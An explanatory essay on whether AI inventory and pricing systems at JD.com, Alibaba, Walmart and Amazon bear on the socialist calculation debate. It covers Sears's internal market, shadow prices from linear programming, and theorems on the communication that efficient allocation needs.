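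JD.com also uses software to choose which products to keep in smaller warehouses close to customers. Such a warehouse can complete an order on its own only if it stocks every item in it. The older rule was to stock the products that had appeared in the most orders. *JD.com Improves Fulfillment Efficiency with Data-driven Integrated Assortment Planning and Inventory Allocation* (2025) describes a method that forecasts how many orders will include each product, then repeatedly drops the least-ordered products and all orders containing them, recounting after each round. Using orders from 18 local warehouses in the first half of May 2024, the researchers calculated that this method would raise the share of orders a local warehouse could complete from 58.29% to 60.50%.

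A second program decides how many units to send to each local warehouse. In tests on two regions, it increased the share of local demand these warehouses could meet, from 57.55% to 58.59%. But lost sales across the regions also rose slightly, from 2.81% to 2.86%. Once the regional warehouse has sent a kettle to one city, it can no longer send it to another.

JD.com now uses both programs across its network in China. The company reports saving about $6.13 million a year on holding stock at local warehouses and $22.32 million on moving it there. Together, these savings equal about 0.02% of its 2021 revenue of $149.3 billion.

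### Alibaba

Alibaba has the largest documented deployment of the four. By October 2025 DeepStock, which combines reinforcement learning with a base-stock formula, placed the orders for every product that Alibaba itself sells on Tmall. It covered more than 100,000 products in about 20 main warehouses, or over a million combinations of product and warehouse. This total excludes goods that other merchants sell through Tmall.

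Xie and colleagues describe three sets of results, each with a different comparison. The first comes from a pilot in July 2024 on 10% of imported products. Turnover time fell by 9.53 days and the stockout rate by 0.83%, relative to the change in the other 90%. However, Alibaba had deliberately picked products with stock problems, and such products tend to improve anyway. If a mistaken order leaves a warehouse with 60 days' worth of kettles, the surplus will shrink under almost any software as customers buy them. Comparing the changes in the two groups (difference-in-differences) doesn't remove this effect, because the other products have no such surplus to sell off.

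In April 2025 Alibaba extended DeepStock to all imported products and 87% of domestic ones. Too few products remained on the old software for a good comparison, so the company used actual delivery times to simulate what the old software would have done that month. Compared with this simulation, DeepStock shortened turnover time by one day for imported products and two days for domestic ones, with no clear change in stockouts.

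These figures are much smaller than the pilot's but cover nearly the whole range of products. Their weakness is that they compare real stock with simulated stock. If suppliers sent less than Alibaba ordered and the simulation missed this, real stock would be lower than simulated stock for a reason unrelated to DeepStock. At the retailer Wang and colleagues studied, simulated orders for individual products were often far from the real ones, although such errors partly cancel out when averaged over many products.

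The gain also varied with sales volume. Among domestic products, turnover time fell by 4.04 days for the fastest sellers and by 0.64 days for the slowest. According to Xie and colleagues, domestic products improved more than imported ones partly because Alibaba had used a simpler and faster method for them, as there were so many to process. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore overstates the quality of the earlier method for domestic products when it describes the system DeepStock was compared with as an "already-tuned incumbent".

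Alibaba estimates that its average stock, assumed to be 5 billion RMB, falls by 350 million RMB (about $50 million), or 7%. Having less money tied up in goods would save it about 13.3 million RMB ($1.8 million) a year, which implies a cost of capital of about 3.8%. This saving doesn't include savings on warehouse space or the cost of developing and running the software.

The third comparison covers July and August 2025, when turnover time for imported products was 20% lower than in the same months of 2024. Alibaba retrains the network about every six weeks, and managers wanted to know whether its performance would last. The result is reassuring, but the researchers warn that they did not rigorously control for other changes between the two years.

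### Walmart

Phillips and Rozworski's main example is Walmart, which announced in July 2025 that it had rebuilt its global supply chain around AI systems that use current data (Goldman, 2025, *How Walmart, Amazon, and other retail giants are using AI*). Walmart introduced the systems first in the United States and then in Costa Rica, Mexico and Canada. They forecast demand, help choose which products to sell, and move stock to where customers need it. Another program, Trend-to-Product, searches social media and other data for new fashions and passes product ideas to the teams that make prototypes and find suppliers.

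Walmart says projects that used to take months now take weeks. This claim is about project speed, so it can't be compared with Alibaba's days of stock or Amazon's change in sales. A comparable result would require turnover times and stockout rates for products or shops that use the new system and for similar ones that don't. Goldman's article doesn't give these figures for Walmart.

Goldman also mentions a forecasting model that Amazon presented in June 2025 and quotes the company's promise of faster shipping and better availability, but gives no figures for the model's accuracy. The American grocer Albertsons says goods now get from its loading docks to its shelves about 15% faster in peak seasons, but readers don't learn what else changed in those shops, so the figure alone doesn't show how well the system works.

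Walmart's size is some evidence that its planning works, because a chain that often had empty shelves or large unsold surpluses would lose customers and money. But Walmart was already the world's largest retailer before it introduced these AI systems, so its size can't show how much they have added.

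## Which market prices do these retailers still depend on?

Walmart plans the movement of goods among its own warehouses and shops, but it buys them from suppliers and sells them to shoppers. In *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), the socialist writers Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski argue that a society could build a planned economy on the methods of such companies. Critics reply that Walmart's plans make sense only because they use prices from outside the company.

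### The argument from Walmart

Phillips and Rozworski (2019) call Walmart "a vast planned economy" in *We're Not Defending Walmart, We're Just Intrigued*, an excerpt from their book. They wrote in *Jacobin* that if Walmart were a country, its economy would be about the size of Switzerland's. Managers set targets and direct where goods go, so one warehouse never bids against another for kettles.

The argument relies mostly on competition. If trade between departments worked better than orders from head office, some rival should have organised itself that way, cut its costs and taken Walmart's customers. Rozworski and Phillips (2019) ask in *Failing to Plan* why companies did not all adopt internal markets long ago. Walmart also plans for millions of products using a great deal of non-price information, a task that Hayek's argument suggests a central office should do badly.

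Phillips and Rozworski want to use these methods for purposes other than profit, because some profitable goods, such as fossil fuels, do harm, and some useful services, such as fast rural internet, are unprofitable. They don't think a new government could take over Walmart and run it unchanged. They concede that, under capitalism, prices are "still inputs into the planning process". Richard Fulmer quotes this on Econlib and objects that they never explain how planners would compare different kinds of goods without prices.

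Comparing Walmart with whole countries exaggerates how much it plans. Frase's *Could Walmart Be a Model for a Socialist Future?* compares Walmart's 2018 revenue of $500 billion with the Soviet economy of 1970 and finds Walmart larger after adjusting for inflation. But a retailer's revenue includes everything it pays suppliers, while national output counts only the value added at each stage. If Walmart spent the same share of its revenue on goods and premises as its rival Sears did in 2007, about $140 billion of the $500 billion would be left. Frase describes many suppliers as "appendages" of Walmart, which is a reason to count some of their work too, although Walmart still pays them a price.

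### Why firms plan internally

The economist Ronald Coase gave an answer to Rozworski and Phillips's question in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). Using a market takes time and money because people have to negotiate prices and enforce contracts, as Chicago magazine explains in an article on Sears. A firm avoids some of this time and expense by giving orders.

Suppose a shop needs 20 kettles and will make a profit of 4 on each, or 80 in total. If it had to negotiate a price with a warehouse, and two managers paid 30 an hour each spent ten minutes doing so, their time would cost 10, an eighth of the profit. An instruction from the ordering software costs almost nothing.

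Coase also explained why firms stop growing. Managers find it harder to organise each additional activity well, so a firm expands only until doing one more activity itself costs as much as buying it from outside. By this reasoning, the argument from competition also works against Phillips and Rozworski. If Walmart's survival shows that planning is the better way to move kettles between warehouses, its decision to buy kettles instead of making them suggests that the market is the better way to get them. They could answer that Walmart buys from outside partly because suppliers pay their workers so little, and that to that extent its decision doesn't show that markets coordinate production better.

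Better software doesn't clearly favour planning either. It makes internal orders easier to calculate, but it can also compare suppliers and negotiate with them, which makes markets easier to use.

### Sears

Sears, once the largest American retailer, tried an internal market. Edward Lampert, a hedge fund manager who had merged Sears with the discount chain Kmart in 2005, announced the new structure in January 2008. Each unit got its own leader and profit and loss statement, according to Progressive Grocer's *Sears Reorganizes Ops In Five Biz Units*. Lampert expected small teams with clear responsibility to make faster and better decisions. If the tools unit wanted help from the IT unit, it had to write a formal agreement or hire an outside contractor.

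The results were often absurd. The appliance unit had to pay the branding unit a fee on sales of Kenmore, Sears's own brand, so it gave rival brands better positions in stores. Marketing chiefs fought over space in the weekly advertising leaflet until Lampert's advisers made the units bid for it. The sporting goods unit then bought space on the cover of the 2011 Mother's Day issue to advertise a minibike popular with young boys.

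Units also refused to cut their prices to bring shoppers in. Suppose selling kettles at a loss of 1 each attracts customers whose other purchases earn 3. Sears would gain 2 per kettle, but the kettle unit would lose 1 and would refuse unless other units paid it. Each of those units would prefer that another one paid. Settling such payments for every product every week is the sort of cost that Coase thought firms existed to avoid.

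Rozworski and Phillips say the business press and former executives agree that the internal market was the "overriding cause" of Sears's troubles. The company's accounts don't support this. Comparable sales, which exclude the effect of opening and closing shops, had already fallen 3.1% in the quarter that ended in February 2007 (Sears Holdings, 2007). They fell a further 4.3% in the following year, while annual profit dropped from $1.5 billion to $826 million (Sears Holdings, 2008). Lampert announced the reorganisation only in the last weeks of that year.

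Rozworski and Phillips also blame the internal market for the state of the shops. They argue that each unit treated upkeep as a cost imposed by someone else, and that investment shrank to less than 1% of revenue. But investment was already down to 1.1% in the year before the new structure took effect, when Sears invested about $580 million and spent $2.9 billion buying back its own shares. Lampert had told investors in 2007 that he wouldn't spend money on shops "simply because our competitors do" (Fortune, 2019). The neglect therefore began with a decision by Sears's leadership. Wahba (2019), in *Sears Could've Been Amazon. Here's How It Blew Its Chances*, cites analysts' estimates that Walmart, Target and other close rivals spent five times as much per square foot as Sears between 2005 and 2012.

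Other explanations for Sears' decline go back further. Home Depot and Lowe's had opened large shops where customers could easily load a washing machine into a car, while Sears was stuck in shopping malls. Mark Cohen, a former Sears executive interviewed in Columbia Business School's *Sears* (2018), blames poor leadership and cost cutting that started before Lampert arrived, and doesn't mention the internal market. Axios' *Sears was retail's cutting edge for a century, until it wasn't* (2017) lists the infighting as one of several failures.

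The internal market probably weakened a company that was already struggling. Sales had dropped from $49.1 billion to $39.9 billion by the time *At Sears, Eddie Lampert's Warring Divisions Model Adds to the Troubles* (Kimes, 2013) made the infighting widely known. They then fell from $36.2 billion to $16.7 billion in the five years before the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2018, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018). Estimating how much of this decline the reorganisation caused would require comparing Sears with similar chains over the same years, which included a severe recession. The internal market was also only partial, because units still had to present their strategies to Lampert and a committee of executives.

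### The prices a retailer uses

A company without an internal market still pays or charges a price when it buys or sells goods, hires workers, or borrows or lends money. Of every $100 that Sears took in during the year to February 2008, about $72 went on goods, buying and premises, $23 on selling and administration, and $2 on depreciation, which spreads the cost of buildings and equipment over their useful lives. That left an operating profit of $3. If goods, buying and premises had cost 5% more and Sears had not raised its own prices, it would have made no operating profit.

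| Price | Examples of decisions that depend on it |
|---|---|
| Supplier's price | How many kettles to order, and from which manufacturer |
| Selling price | How much unsold stock to risk for the sake of a sale |
| Wages | Whether to hire warehouse staff or install machines |
| Freight | Whether to serve a city from a distant warehouse |
| Rent | Where to keep stock, and which shops to keep open |
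| Cost of capital | How much money to tie up in stock and buildings |

One decision can depend on several of these prices. Suppose that storing a kettle in a city warehouse costs 2 more in rent than storing it in the countryside, but saves 3 in freight. The retailer should use the city warehouse. If demand from other companies for the same space raises the extra rent to 4, the countryside becomes cheaper, even though the distances and the demand for kettles haven't changed.

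The cost of capital matters in a similar way. If capital cost 8% instead of 3.8%, Alibaba's reduction in stock would save 28 million RMB a year instead of 13.3 million. The warehouses would hold the same stock in both cases, but it would be worth spending about twice as much on the software.

A plan that uses market prices also reproduces their faults. Fossil fuel prices leave out much of the damage from greenhouse gases, so software that minimises freight costs will ship goods further than it would if hauliers paid for that damage. On wages, Walmart's founder, Sam Walton, said that the company's success depended on low pay. Frase points out that a democratic successor to Walmart would have to decide whether to accept some higher prices to treat workers better. If it paid them more, the cheapest way to run a warehouse might change. Walmart's plans are therefore efficient only for the wages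 and fuel prices it faces now.

### Decisions that the ordering software leaves to people

DeepStock, Alibaba's ordering software, calculates how many kettles to buy only after people have decided to sell them, chosen a manufacturer and agreed a price. It takes the supplier and usual lead time as given. Staff must also decide whether to develop a new model, build another warehouse or close a shop.

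Sears shows how much can depend on these choices. It closed its catalogue in 1993, when the business had been losing as much as $1 million a day. It also dismantled the distribution network behind the catalogue, then had to rebuild many of the basics when it opened an online shop in 1997. Sears also closed its product-testing laboratory to save $7 million a year. According to Cohen, the laboratory would have caught a fault in a gas cooker that could tip over under the weight of a turkey on its open door. Sears had to recall every one it had sold.

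Good replenishment software would not have prevented either mistake, and market prices didn't prevent them. The accounts recorded the catalogue's losses correctly, but they couldn't show what its distribution network would be worth once people shopped online, because that depended on future events. A manager can use prices to add up the known costs of an option, but still has to judge what it will bring in.

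A retailer can also drop a product or leave a town where it loses money, and its customers can shop elsewhere. A state planning office would still have to supply the town's residents. *Squaring the Circular Economy*, in American Affairs, objects to Phillips and Rozworski's comparison because chief executives and state planners differ in their goals, methods and powers.

### Checking a plan against outside prices

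Kónya, in *Planned Economy and Economic Planning*, applies Mises's argument about state enterprises to Walmart and Amazon. Both companies handle an enormous range of goods, but mostly at the last stage of production, between the manufacturer and the shopper. Mises granted that even a socialist state would have prices of a kind at that stage. The harder choices come earlier, when steel could still become kettles, rails or machine tools. Kónya concludes that planning without prices is so difficult because of this kind of complexity, not because of the volume of goods.

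Outside prices also let a company check its own costs. If Walmart spends 900 on sending its own truck to a shop and a haulier would charge 1,000, Walmart should use its own truck. If the haulier's price falls to 800, Walmart should hire the haulier unless it can cut its own costs. Kónya imagines Walmart owning every truck in the world. It would then have no haulier's price to compare with, and could only estimate the cost from other kinds of transport. The economist Murray Rothbard argued that this problem limits the size of firms, because the more of a resource one owner controls, the less accurately they can judge what it is worth.

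The example only partly undermines the case for planning. Walmart would still buy fuel, hire drivers and pay for new trucks, so it could work out most of the cost of a trip. It would have more trouble learning what the trip was worth to somebody else, such as a farmer who would pay 1,500 to get ripe fruit to market. Walmart could ask farmers for bids, or calculate a value for truck time from its own plans. Its estimates would probably get gradually worse as more of its inputs lost their market prices.

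DeepStock gives a partial test of whether a plan needs money prices at all, because both parts of its objective function are physical measures: turnover time in days, and the percentage of days that end with no stock. With the weights that Xie and colleagues report from one set of tests, the software was in effect trying to minimise

score = 2 × stockout rate + turnover time.

A plan with a stockout rate of 5% and a turnover time of 20 days scores 30. A plan with 4% and 21.5 days scores 29.5, which is slightly better because lower scores are better. The software can choose between them without data on what the goods cost. Since Alibaba orders its own stock this way, routine replenishment doesn't need an objective measured in money. This counts against any version of the Austrian reply in which every decision requires a price.

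People still have to choose the weight of 2. If they chose 1, the plans would score 25 and 25.5, and the ranking would reverse. Alibaba's staff set objectives for service and turnover, and its systems convert these into weights. The right weights also differ between products. In the company's earlier software, staff prioritised keeping bestsellers in stock and selling slow-moving products quickly.

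A retailer can check such a weight by comparing the costs in money. Suppose it sells 1,000 kettles a day and makes a profit of 4 on each. One percentage point of stockouts is 3.65 days a year, so it could lose the retailer up to 14,600. Two extra days of turnover mean keeping another 2,000 kettles in the warehouse. The two costs are equal if holding a kettle costs 7.30 a year, or about 0.14 a week. If holding a kettle actually costs 0.50 a week, a weight of 2 makes the software hold too much stock. A retailer that didn't know its profit per kettle or the cost of warehouse space couldn't do this calculation.

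A public agency might reasonably decide how to weigh shortages against storage without using market prices. For instance, a hospital could decide that it must almost never run out of a certain drug, and accept whatever storage that takes. This gets harder when the drug competes with vaccines and food for refrigerated space, because a separate rule for each good may require more space than exists.

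DeepStock also receives each product's profit margin, which Alibaba can calculate only from market prices. The score doesn't include profit, so the network would use the margin mainly as a clue to how a product sells or which objectives staff have set for it. Replenishment might work almost as well without the margin, but deciding whether to sell the product at all would be much harder.

### Retailers that set prices with AI

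Retailers also use prices to correct their plans. When Sears had too much stock in 2007, it cut prices to clear the excess. IBTimes UK's *Walmart's AI Pricing Plan Could Let Prices Shift Hourly* cites a count of 68,926 price changes in Walmart's online marketplace in 2025, of which 53% were reductions. Amazon made 116,509 changes.

Companies increasingly use AI to choose such prices. In *Who Uses AI for Pricing?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City study, Adams, Liu and Miller (2026) counted American job advertisements that mentioned both pricing and AI skills. These jobs' share of all pricing jobs rose more than tenfold between 2010 and 2024, even as pricing jobs became a smaller share of all jobs. The study covers every sector, and the employers with the most such advertisements include a consultancy, a carmaker and a bank, so it is weak evidence about shops in particular.

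Large firms were more likely to adopt AI pricing. When AI jobs rose by one percentage point as a share of a firm's pricing jobs, its sales grew by a little over 1% and its markups, the gap between price and cost, grew by 0.3%. AI didn't necessarily cause this growth, because successful firms may have had more money to spend on it.

Paper labels used to limit how often physical shops could change prices. Walmart planned to put electronic shelf labels in all 4,600 of its American stores by the end of 2026. Staff can use them to change the price of any of 120,000 products within minutes, a job that took up to two days with paper. Legislators and consumer groups fear that shops will charge more whenever demand is high. Walmart denies this, and says that prices in a store are the same for every customer at all times of day. A 2024 study of more than 100 grocery stores found virtually no such surge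 pricing before or after shops installed the labels, although the labels make it much easier.

A shop could use them to run something like Lange's procedure, raising the price when kettles sell too fast and lowering it when they pile up. But the Board in Lange's scheme looks for the price at which supply matches demand, while a retailer looks for the one that earns it the most. Suppose a shop with no rivals nearby has 120 kettles that it can't return or sell later, and customers will buy 200 − 10*p* of them at a price of *p*. At a price of 8 it would sell all 120 for a total of 960. At 10 it would sell only 100 but take in 1,000, so pricing software that maximised revenue would leave 20 kettles unsold. That price would make kettles look scarcer than they were. A competing shop that charged 9 would draw customers away and push the price down, so how accurately the price reflects scarcity depends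 partly on whether shoppers can buy elsewhere.

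## Can an optimiser calculate its own prices?

A program that plans the use of a limited resource can also calculate how much one more unit of it would advance the planner's objective. Economists call this gain the resource's shadow price. A retailer can therefore have a price for the space in its own warehouse even if it never rents any out. Such prices matter to the dispute over planning because Mises thought that planners without a market for producer goods would have no common unit for comparing those goods.

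### Linear programming

Linear programming is a way of finding the best plan when the objective and all the limits are simple weighted sums. Suppose a warehouse handles kettles and toasters. Each kettle adds 3 to the objective and needs one unit of storage and two of labour. Each toaster adds 2 and needs one unit of each. The warehouse has 100 units of storage and 150 of labour. With *x* kettles and *y* toasters, neither of which can be negative, the planner's problem is to

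maximise 3*x* + 2*y*

subject to *x* + *y* ≤ 100 (storage)

and 2*x* + *y* ≤ 150 (labour).

Filling the warehouse with toasters gives 200, and using all the labour on kettles gives 225. The best plan is to make 50 of each, which uses up both resources and gives 250.

If the warehouse gains one unit of storage, the planner can switch to 49 kettles and 52 toasters. This plan uses 101 units of storage and the same 150 units of labour, and the objective rises to 251. The shadow price of storage is therefore 1. One more unit of labour instead allows 51 kettles and 49 toasters, which also gives 251, so the shadow price of labour is also 1.

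A second linear program, called the dual, finds the same prices directly. It looks for a storage price *s* and a labour price *w*, neither of them negative, that

minimise 100*s* + 150*w*

subject to *s* + 2*w* ≥ 3 (kettles)

and *s* + *w* ≥ 2 (toasters).

The two conditions require the resources used by a product to cost at least as much as the product adds to the objective. The solution is *s* = 1 and *w* = 1, for a total of 250. Whenever a best plan exists, the two programs have the same best value, so the prices also prove that the plan is the best one. No product adds more than its resources cost, and the resources cost 250 in total, so no plan can give more than 250.

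The planner can use the prices to judge a new product. A blender that needs two units of storage and one of labour uses resources worth 3, so it is worth handling if it adds more than 3 to the objective. A planner who knows the weight of each final good, the amount of each resource and what every product needs can calculate an exchange rate between storage and labour, so for a problem like this one, Mises was wrong to think that planners could never compare the two. The harder part of his objection is where those figures would come from, and whether anyone could do the calculation for a whole economy.

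The calculated prices depend especially on the weights. If the weight of a toaster falls from 2 to 1.4, the plan of 50 each gives 220, while 75 kettles and no toasters gives 225. That second plan leaves a quarter of the warehouse empty, so more storage is worth nothing.

| Weight of a toaster | Best plan | Shadow price of storage | Shadow price of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 75 kettles | 0 | 1.5 |
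| 1.6 | 50 kettles, 50 toasters | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 50 kettles, 50 toasters | 1 | 1 |
| 2.8 | 50 kettles, 50 toasters | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| 3.5 | 100 toasters | 3.5 | 0 |

The best plan is the same for every weight between 1.5 and 3, but the shadow prices change with the weight. Two planners using different weights in that range could therefore agree on what the warehouse should do today but disagree about whether to build more storage or hire more staff. A retailer can take its weights from profits, which depend on market prices, or have its staff choose them, as Alibaba did. A planning office would have to choose weights for everything it produced, or infer them from what consumers buy, as Lange proposed.

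Shadow prices also hold only for fairly small changes. Doubling the storage to 200 units would add 50 to the objective, not 100, because labour would run out first. Nor do the prices always determine the plan. At prices of 1 and 1, the resources for a kettle or a toaster cost exactly what the product adds to the objective. A manager who knew only the prices would have no reason to choose 50 kettles over 5 or 500, so the planner would have to send quantities as well.

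The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich discovered these valuations in 1939, while working out how a plywood trust should divide its logs among different machines. He later called them "objectively determined valuations" because they follow from the plan's resources and goals, not from bargaining. They are objective only once somebody has set those goals. Soviet planners were slow to use them.

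### Amazon's capacity prices

*Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management* (Eisenach, Ghai and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by Amazon researchers, applies shadow prices to a warehouse with a very large number of products. The products share storage space and inbound capacity, the amount of goods staff can receive in a week. Amazon's DirectBackprop network chooses the order for each product separately, so the combined orders can exceed what the warehouse can hold. Choosing all the orders together would avoid this, but that problem is too large to solve directly.

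The researchers instead charge each product for the capacity it uses:

adjusted reward = reward − storage price × space occupied − inbound price × capacity used by deliveries.

The ordering software then maximises the adjusted reward for each product separately. It doesn't need data on the other products, because their demand for space affects the two prices.

For example, the Christmas kettle sells for 10, costs 6 and has a salvage value of 4, and the best order is 113. Suppose a coffee grinder has the same cost, salvage value and demand but sells for 16. Its best order is 129, for a total of 242 units. If staff can receive only 220, an inbound price of 1 per unit brings the total down to that limit. This is equivalent to raising the cost of both products to 7, so the kettle order falls to 100 and the grinder order to 120. The kettle order falls further because a missed kettle sale loses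 less profit. The price alone determines the quantities here because each extra kettle is less likely to sell than the one before.

Someone has to set the price before anyone knows the demand. The usual method is model predictive control, in which a program forecasts demand, simulates the coming weeks, searches for prices at which the planned stock will fit, and repeats this every week with new data. Eisenach and colleagues give two reasons for replacing it. The neural ordering software uses many kinds of data besides demand, so the simulation would have to forecast all of them together. The prices produced by model predictive control are also "notoriously volatile", which the researchers illustrate with records from a working system at a large online retailer.

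Their alternative is a neural network called the neural coordinator, which predicts the prices directly. The basic training procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers draw a possible sequence of capacity limits and run a simulation on past data, using the coordinator's current prices.
2. For each week of the simulation, they search for the prices that would have kept stock within the limits, given the demand that really followed.
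3. The coordinator learns to predict those prices from what it could have known at the time.
4. They repeat the process, because the improved prices lead to new stock levels, for which the coordinator also needs examples.

In the experiments they used a faster approximation, which adjusts the coordinator with gradients in much the same way as the ordering software.

After training, the coordinator receives the capacity limits and totals each week, including orders, stock, deliveries and expected demand. It produces prices for the current week and forecasts prices for later weeks. The ordering software needs the forecasts because goods ordered today take up space only when they arrive. Lange's Central Planning Board also worked from totals, but it changed a price only after seeing a shortage or surplus, while the coordinator tries to predict the right price before either occurs.

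Testing this was difficult because Amazon has only one history of capacity limits, and that history depends on its own decisions, such as offering one-day delivery. The researchers therefore invented limits with sudden jumps, like those when a building opens or closes. They tested the system in simulations on past data (backtests), using 250,000 products over the year from May 2022 and 100 invented sequences of limits. The simulations covered only storage and treated all products as equally large.

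| Ordering method | Source of capacity prices | Average excess over the limit | Weeks more than 10% over | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | None | 31.4% | 42.2% | 102.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | Neural coordinator | 2.4% | 10.7% | 100.7 |
| Base-stock policy | None | 26.5% | 38.7% | 100.0 |
| Base-stock policy | Model predictive control | 5.3% | 17.6% | 99.1 |

With the coordinator's prices, the average excess fell by more than 90%, while the reward fell by only 1.4%. The new system also earned more than the old one, 100.7 against 99.1, but probably because of better ordering, since the gap was even wider without capacity prices. The coordinator's contribution seems to be the smaller excess. However, the researchers didn't combine the coordinator with the base-stock policy, so the table doesn't fully separate its effect from that of better ordering.

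A capacity price discourages orders but doesn't enforce the limit. Even with the coordinator, stock exceeded the limit by more than 10% in about one week in nine. A real warehouse would then have had to turn goods away or find space elsewhere. Many of the invented limits were much tighter than real ones, and the researchers point out that a company facing such tight limits would build more capacity. They left a test against Amazon's actual past limits for future work.

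Amazon's capacity prices also depend on the market, because the reward does. If kettles sell for more, the space they occupy becomes more valuable.

### How much people need to communicate

The coordinator can work from totals because Amazon already has the data on every product. In an economy, the information is spread among many people and firms. The economist Leonid Hurwicz formalised this problem in 1960. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* describes his idea of a mechanism, in which people send messages to each other or to a centre, and a fixed rule turns the messages into an outcome. Markets and planning offices both fit this description, so economists can compare how much communication each needs.

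*The Informational Size of Message Spaces* (Mount and Reiter, 1974) proved that no mechanism can reach efficient outcomes with smaller messages than a competitive market uses. Hurwicz independently reached a similar result. An outcome is efficient if nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. The size of a message is roughly how many separate numbers it contains.

The theorem assumes that people trade goods they can divide into any amount, and that they prefer mixtures of goods to extremes. It also assumes that one person's consumption doesn't affect anyone else, and that each person responds to messages truthfully, using only their own knowledge. Small changes in people's circumstances must not cause sudden jumps in the messages. Without some such condition, a mechanism could encode two numbers as one by alternating their digits, turning 0.12 and 0.34 into 0.1324.

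In a competitive market with *K* people and *L* goods, the message contains *K*(*L* − 1) numbers. For 1,000 people and 50 goods, that is 49,000 numbers, made up of 49 relative prices and 49 quantities for each person except the last, whose trades follow from everyone else's. *The Competitive Allocation Process Is Informationally Efficient Uniquely* (Jordan, 1982) proved that the competitive market is the only mechanism with messages this small, if nobody may end up worse off than they started and some further technical conditions hold.

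How much this saves depends on how complicated people's tastes are. For the simple tastes that Jordan considers first, a person could report everything relevant in 99 numbers, 50 for what they own and 49 for what they like. A full report from everyone would be only about twice as long as the market's message. More complicated tastes might take thousands of numbers per person to describe, or be impossible to describe completely, while the market's message would stay the same length.

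The theorem establishes that the market uses the least communication, but its advantage over other mechanisms can also be small. Jordan describes a mechanism that maximises a measure of total welfare while leaving nobody worse off than before. It needs *KL* numbers, which is 50,000 in this example, or about 2% more than the market.

The theorem also applies only to the communication needed to check that an outcome is efficient. Finding that outcome may take many rounds of messages. The theorem does not require anyone to own or sell anything, so Lange's Board could announce the same prices and receive the same replies as a market.

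### Why efficient plans reveal prices

*The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) proves that any exchange of messages that finds the allocation with the highest total value to everyone must also reveal prices that support it, meaning prices at which each person would choose what the allocation gives them. The result covers indivisible goods as well, and it holds even if the participants are completely honest and nobody mentions a price.

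Suppose a planner has one machine and two factories want it. The first reports that the machine is worth at least 60 to it, and the second that it is worth at most 50, so the planner knows the first should get it. Any number from 50 to 60 would work as a price, because the first factory would be willing to pay it and the second would gain nothing by paying it. If the second had instead reported "at most 70", no such price would exist, but the planner also wouldn't know which factory should get the machine.

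A planner who wants to avoid prices altogether therefore can't be sure of having found the best allocation. The planner may never write the prices down, but could work them out from the messages. The result doesn't show that anyone must pay these prices or that they must come from a market.

However, the prices can be much more complicated than those in a shop. Suppose a factory needs both a press and a cutter to make kettles. The pair is worth 30 to it, but one machine alone is worth nothing. Another factory values either machine at 20 but has no use for a second one. The best plan gives both machines to the kettle factory. To keep the other factory from wanting one, each machine must cost at least 20, but then the pair costs at least 40 and the kettle factory won't buy it. So no separate prices for the two machines work. A price of 25 for the pair and 20 for a single machine would let both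 factories make the right choice.

Thirty different machines make more than a billion possible bundles, and in the worst case the participants must reveal a price for every one. This affects markets as much as planners, because a market that sells each machine separately can also miss the best allocation. The problem is less serious for many consumer goods. If the goods are substitutes in a certain strict sense, one price per item is enough. If all the items are identical, the participants can come very close to the best allocation with little communication.

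Prices may also fail to determine who gets what. *Market tallies* (Vaccari, 2026) studies markets in which each seller has one good. Even at the right prices, several buyers may choose the same seller while another seller has no customers. Someone then needs a rule for assigning buyers to sellers, just as the planner in the warehouse example had to send quantities.

The theorem about small messages fails in a different way when there are externalities, which are the effects of one person's actions on others. Mount and Reiter cite an example by Hurwicz in which an externality requires larger messages. If a kettle factory's smoke harms its neighbours, the price of kettles doesn't include that harm, so the neighbours have to communicate it separately.

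Calculated prices have an advantage here, because an optimiser can calculate a price for smoke even though nobody trades it. Suppose each kettle in the warehouse example causes one unit of smoke and the planner allows 40 units. The best plan becomes 40 kettles and 60 toasters, for a total of 240. Smoke then has a shadow price of 1, the shadow price of storage rises to 2, and that of labour is zero because some labour is idle. The planner still has to decide how much smoke to allow.

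### Asking once or many times

A planning office could ask everyone for one report and then calculate the plan, or exchange messages with them repeatedly. *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction* (Dobzinski, Nisan and Oren, 2013) compares the two approaches. In its simpler case, there are as many machines as factories, and each factory needs one machine from a list of those it can use. Only the factory knows its list. The planner wants to supply as many factories as possible.

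If each of 10,000 factories may send only one short message, the planner can guarantee at most roughly a hundredth of the maximum number of matches, ignoring constant factors. Three rounds of short messages raise the guarantee to about a tenth. Getting as close to the maximum as desired takes somewhat more rounds, but the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of factories.

The method with many rounds uses prices, which start at zero for every machine. In each round, every factory without a machine names a machine that would benefit it most at current prices. The planner gives each named machine to a factory that named it, taking it from its previous holder if necessary, and raises its price slightly. As popular machines become more expensive, factories switch to others. A machine's price is in effect a record of how many times factories have asked for it.

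Dobzinski and colleagues see their results as supporting Hayek, but they note that Lange's form of planning is also interactive and can convey information as well as a market can. The results therefore count against planning that collects information only once.

Even that conclusion depends on the messages being short. A factory could describe its entire list with 10,000 yes-or-no answers, or 1,250 bytes. The lists of all 10,000 factories would total 12.5 megabytes, less than many phone videos. The limit is much more serious in the paper's other case, where factories want bundles of machines and a complete report would have to cover every possible bundle.

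Other research describes cases where a single report is enough. *Efficiency of Resource Allocation by Uninformed Demand* (Groves and Hart) studies a large team of firms that share a resource. Each firm sends one request based on its own information and receives exactly that amount until the resource runs out. If the firms calculate their requests in the right way, output per firm approaches the best possible level as the number of firms grows. *Social Surplus Maximization in Sponsored Search Auctions Requires Communication* (Evren, 2023) finds that advertisers seeking places on a search page can hardly do better than send their bids straight to the website. Each advertiser in that model has only one number to report, the value of a click, so further rounds could save very little.

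### Calculated prices and paid prices

Linear programming works only if the figures are true. Suppose the toaster manager knows that a toaster should have a weight of 1.4, but reports 3.5 to get more space. The optimiser fills the warehouse with 100 toasters. Their true value is 140, while the best plan would have given 225. The optimiser's arithmetic and shadow prices are correct for the figures it received.

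The manager's lie would lose the department money if it had to pay the shadow prices out of its earnings. The false report raises the price of storage to 3.5, so the department would lose 2.1 on each toaster, or 210 in total. But the department doesn't pay a price that exists only inside the calculation. Amazon's ordering software still responds to such prices because it was trained to maximise the adjusted reward, but a manager whose bonus depends on toaster sales has a reason to exaggerate.

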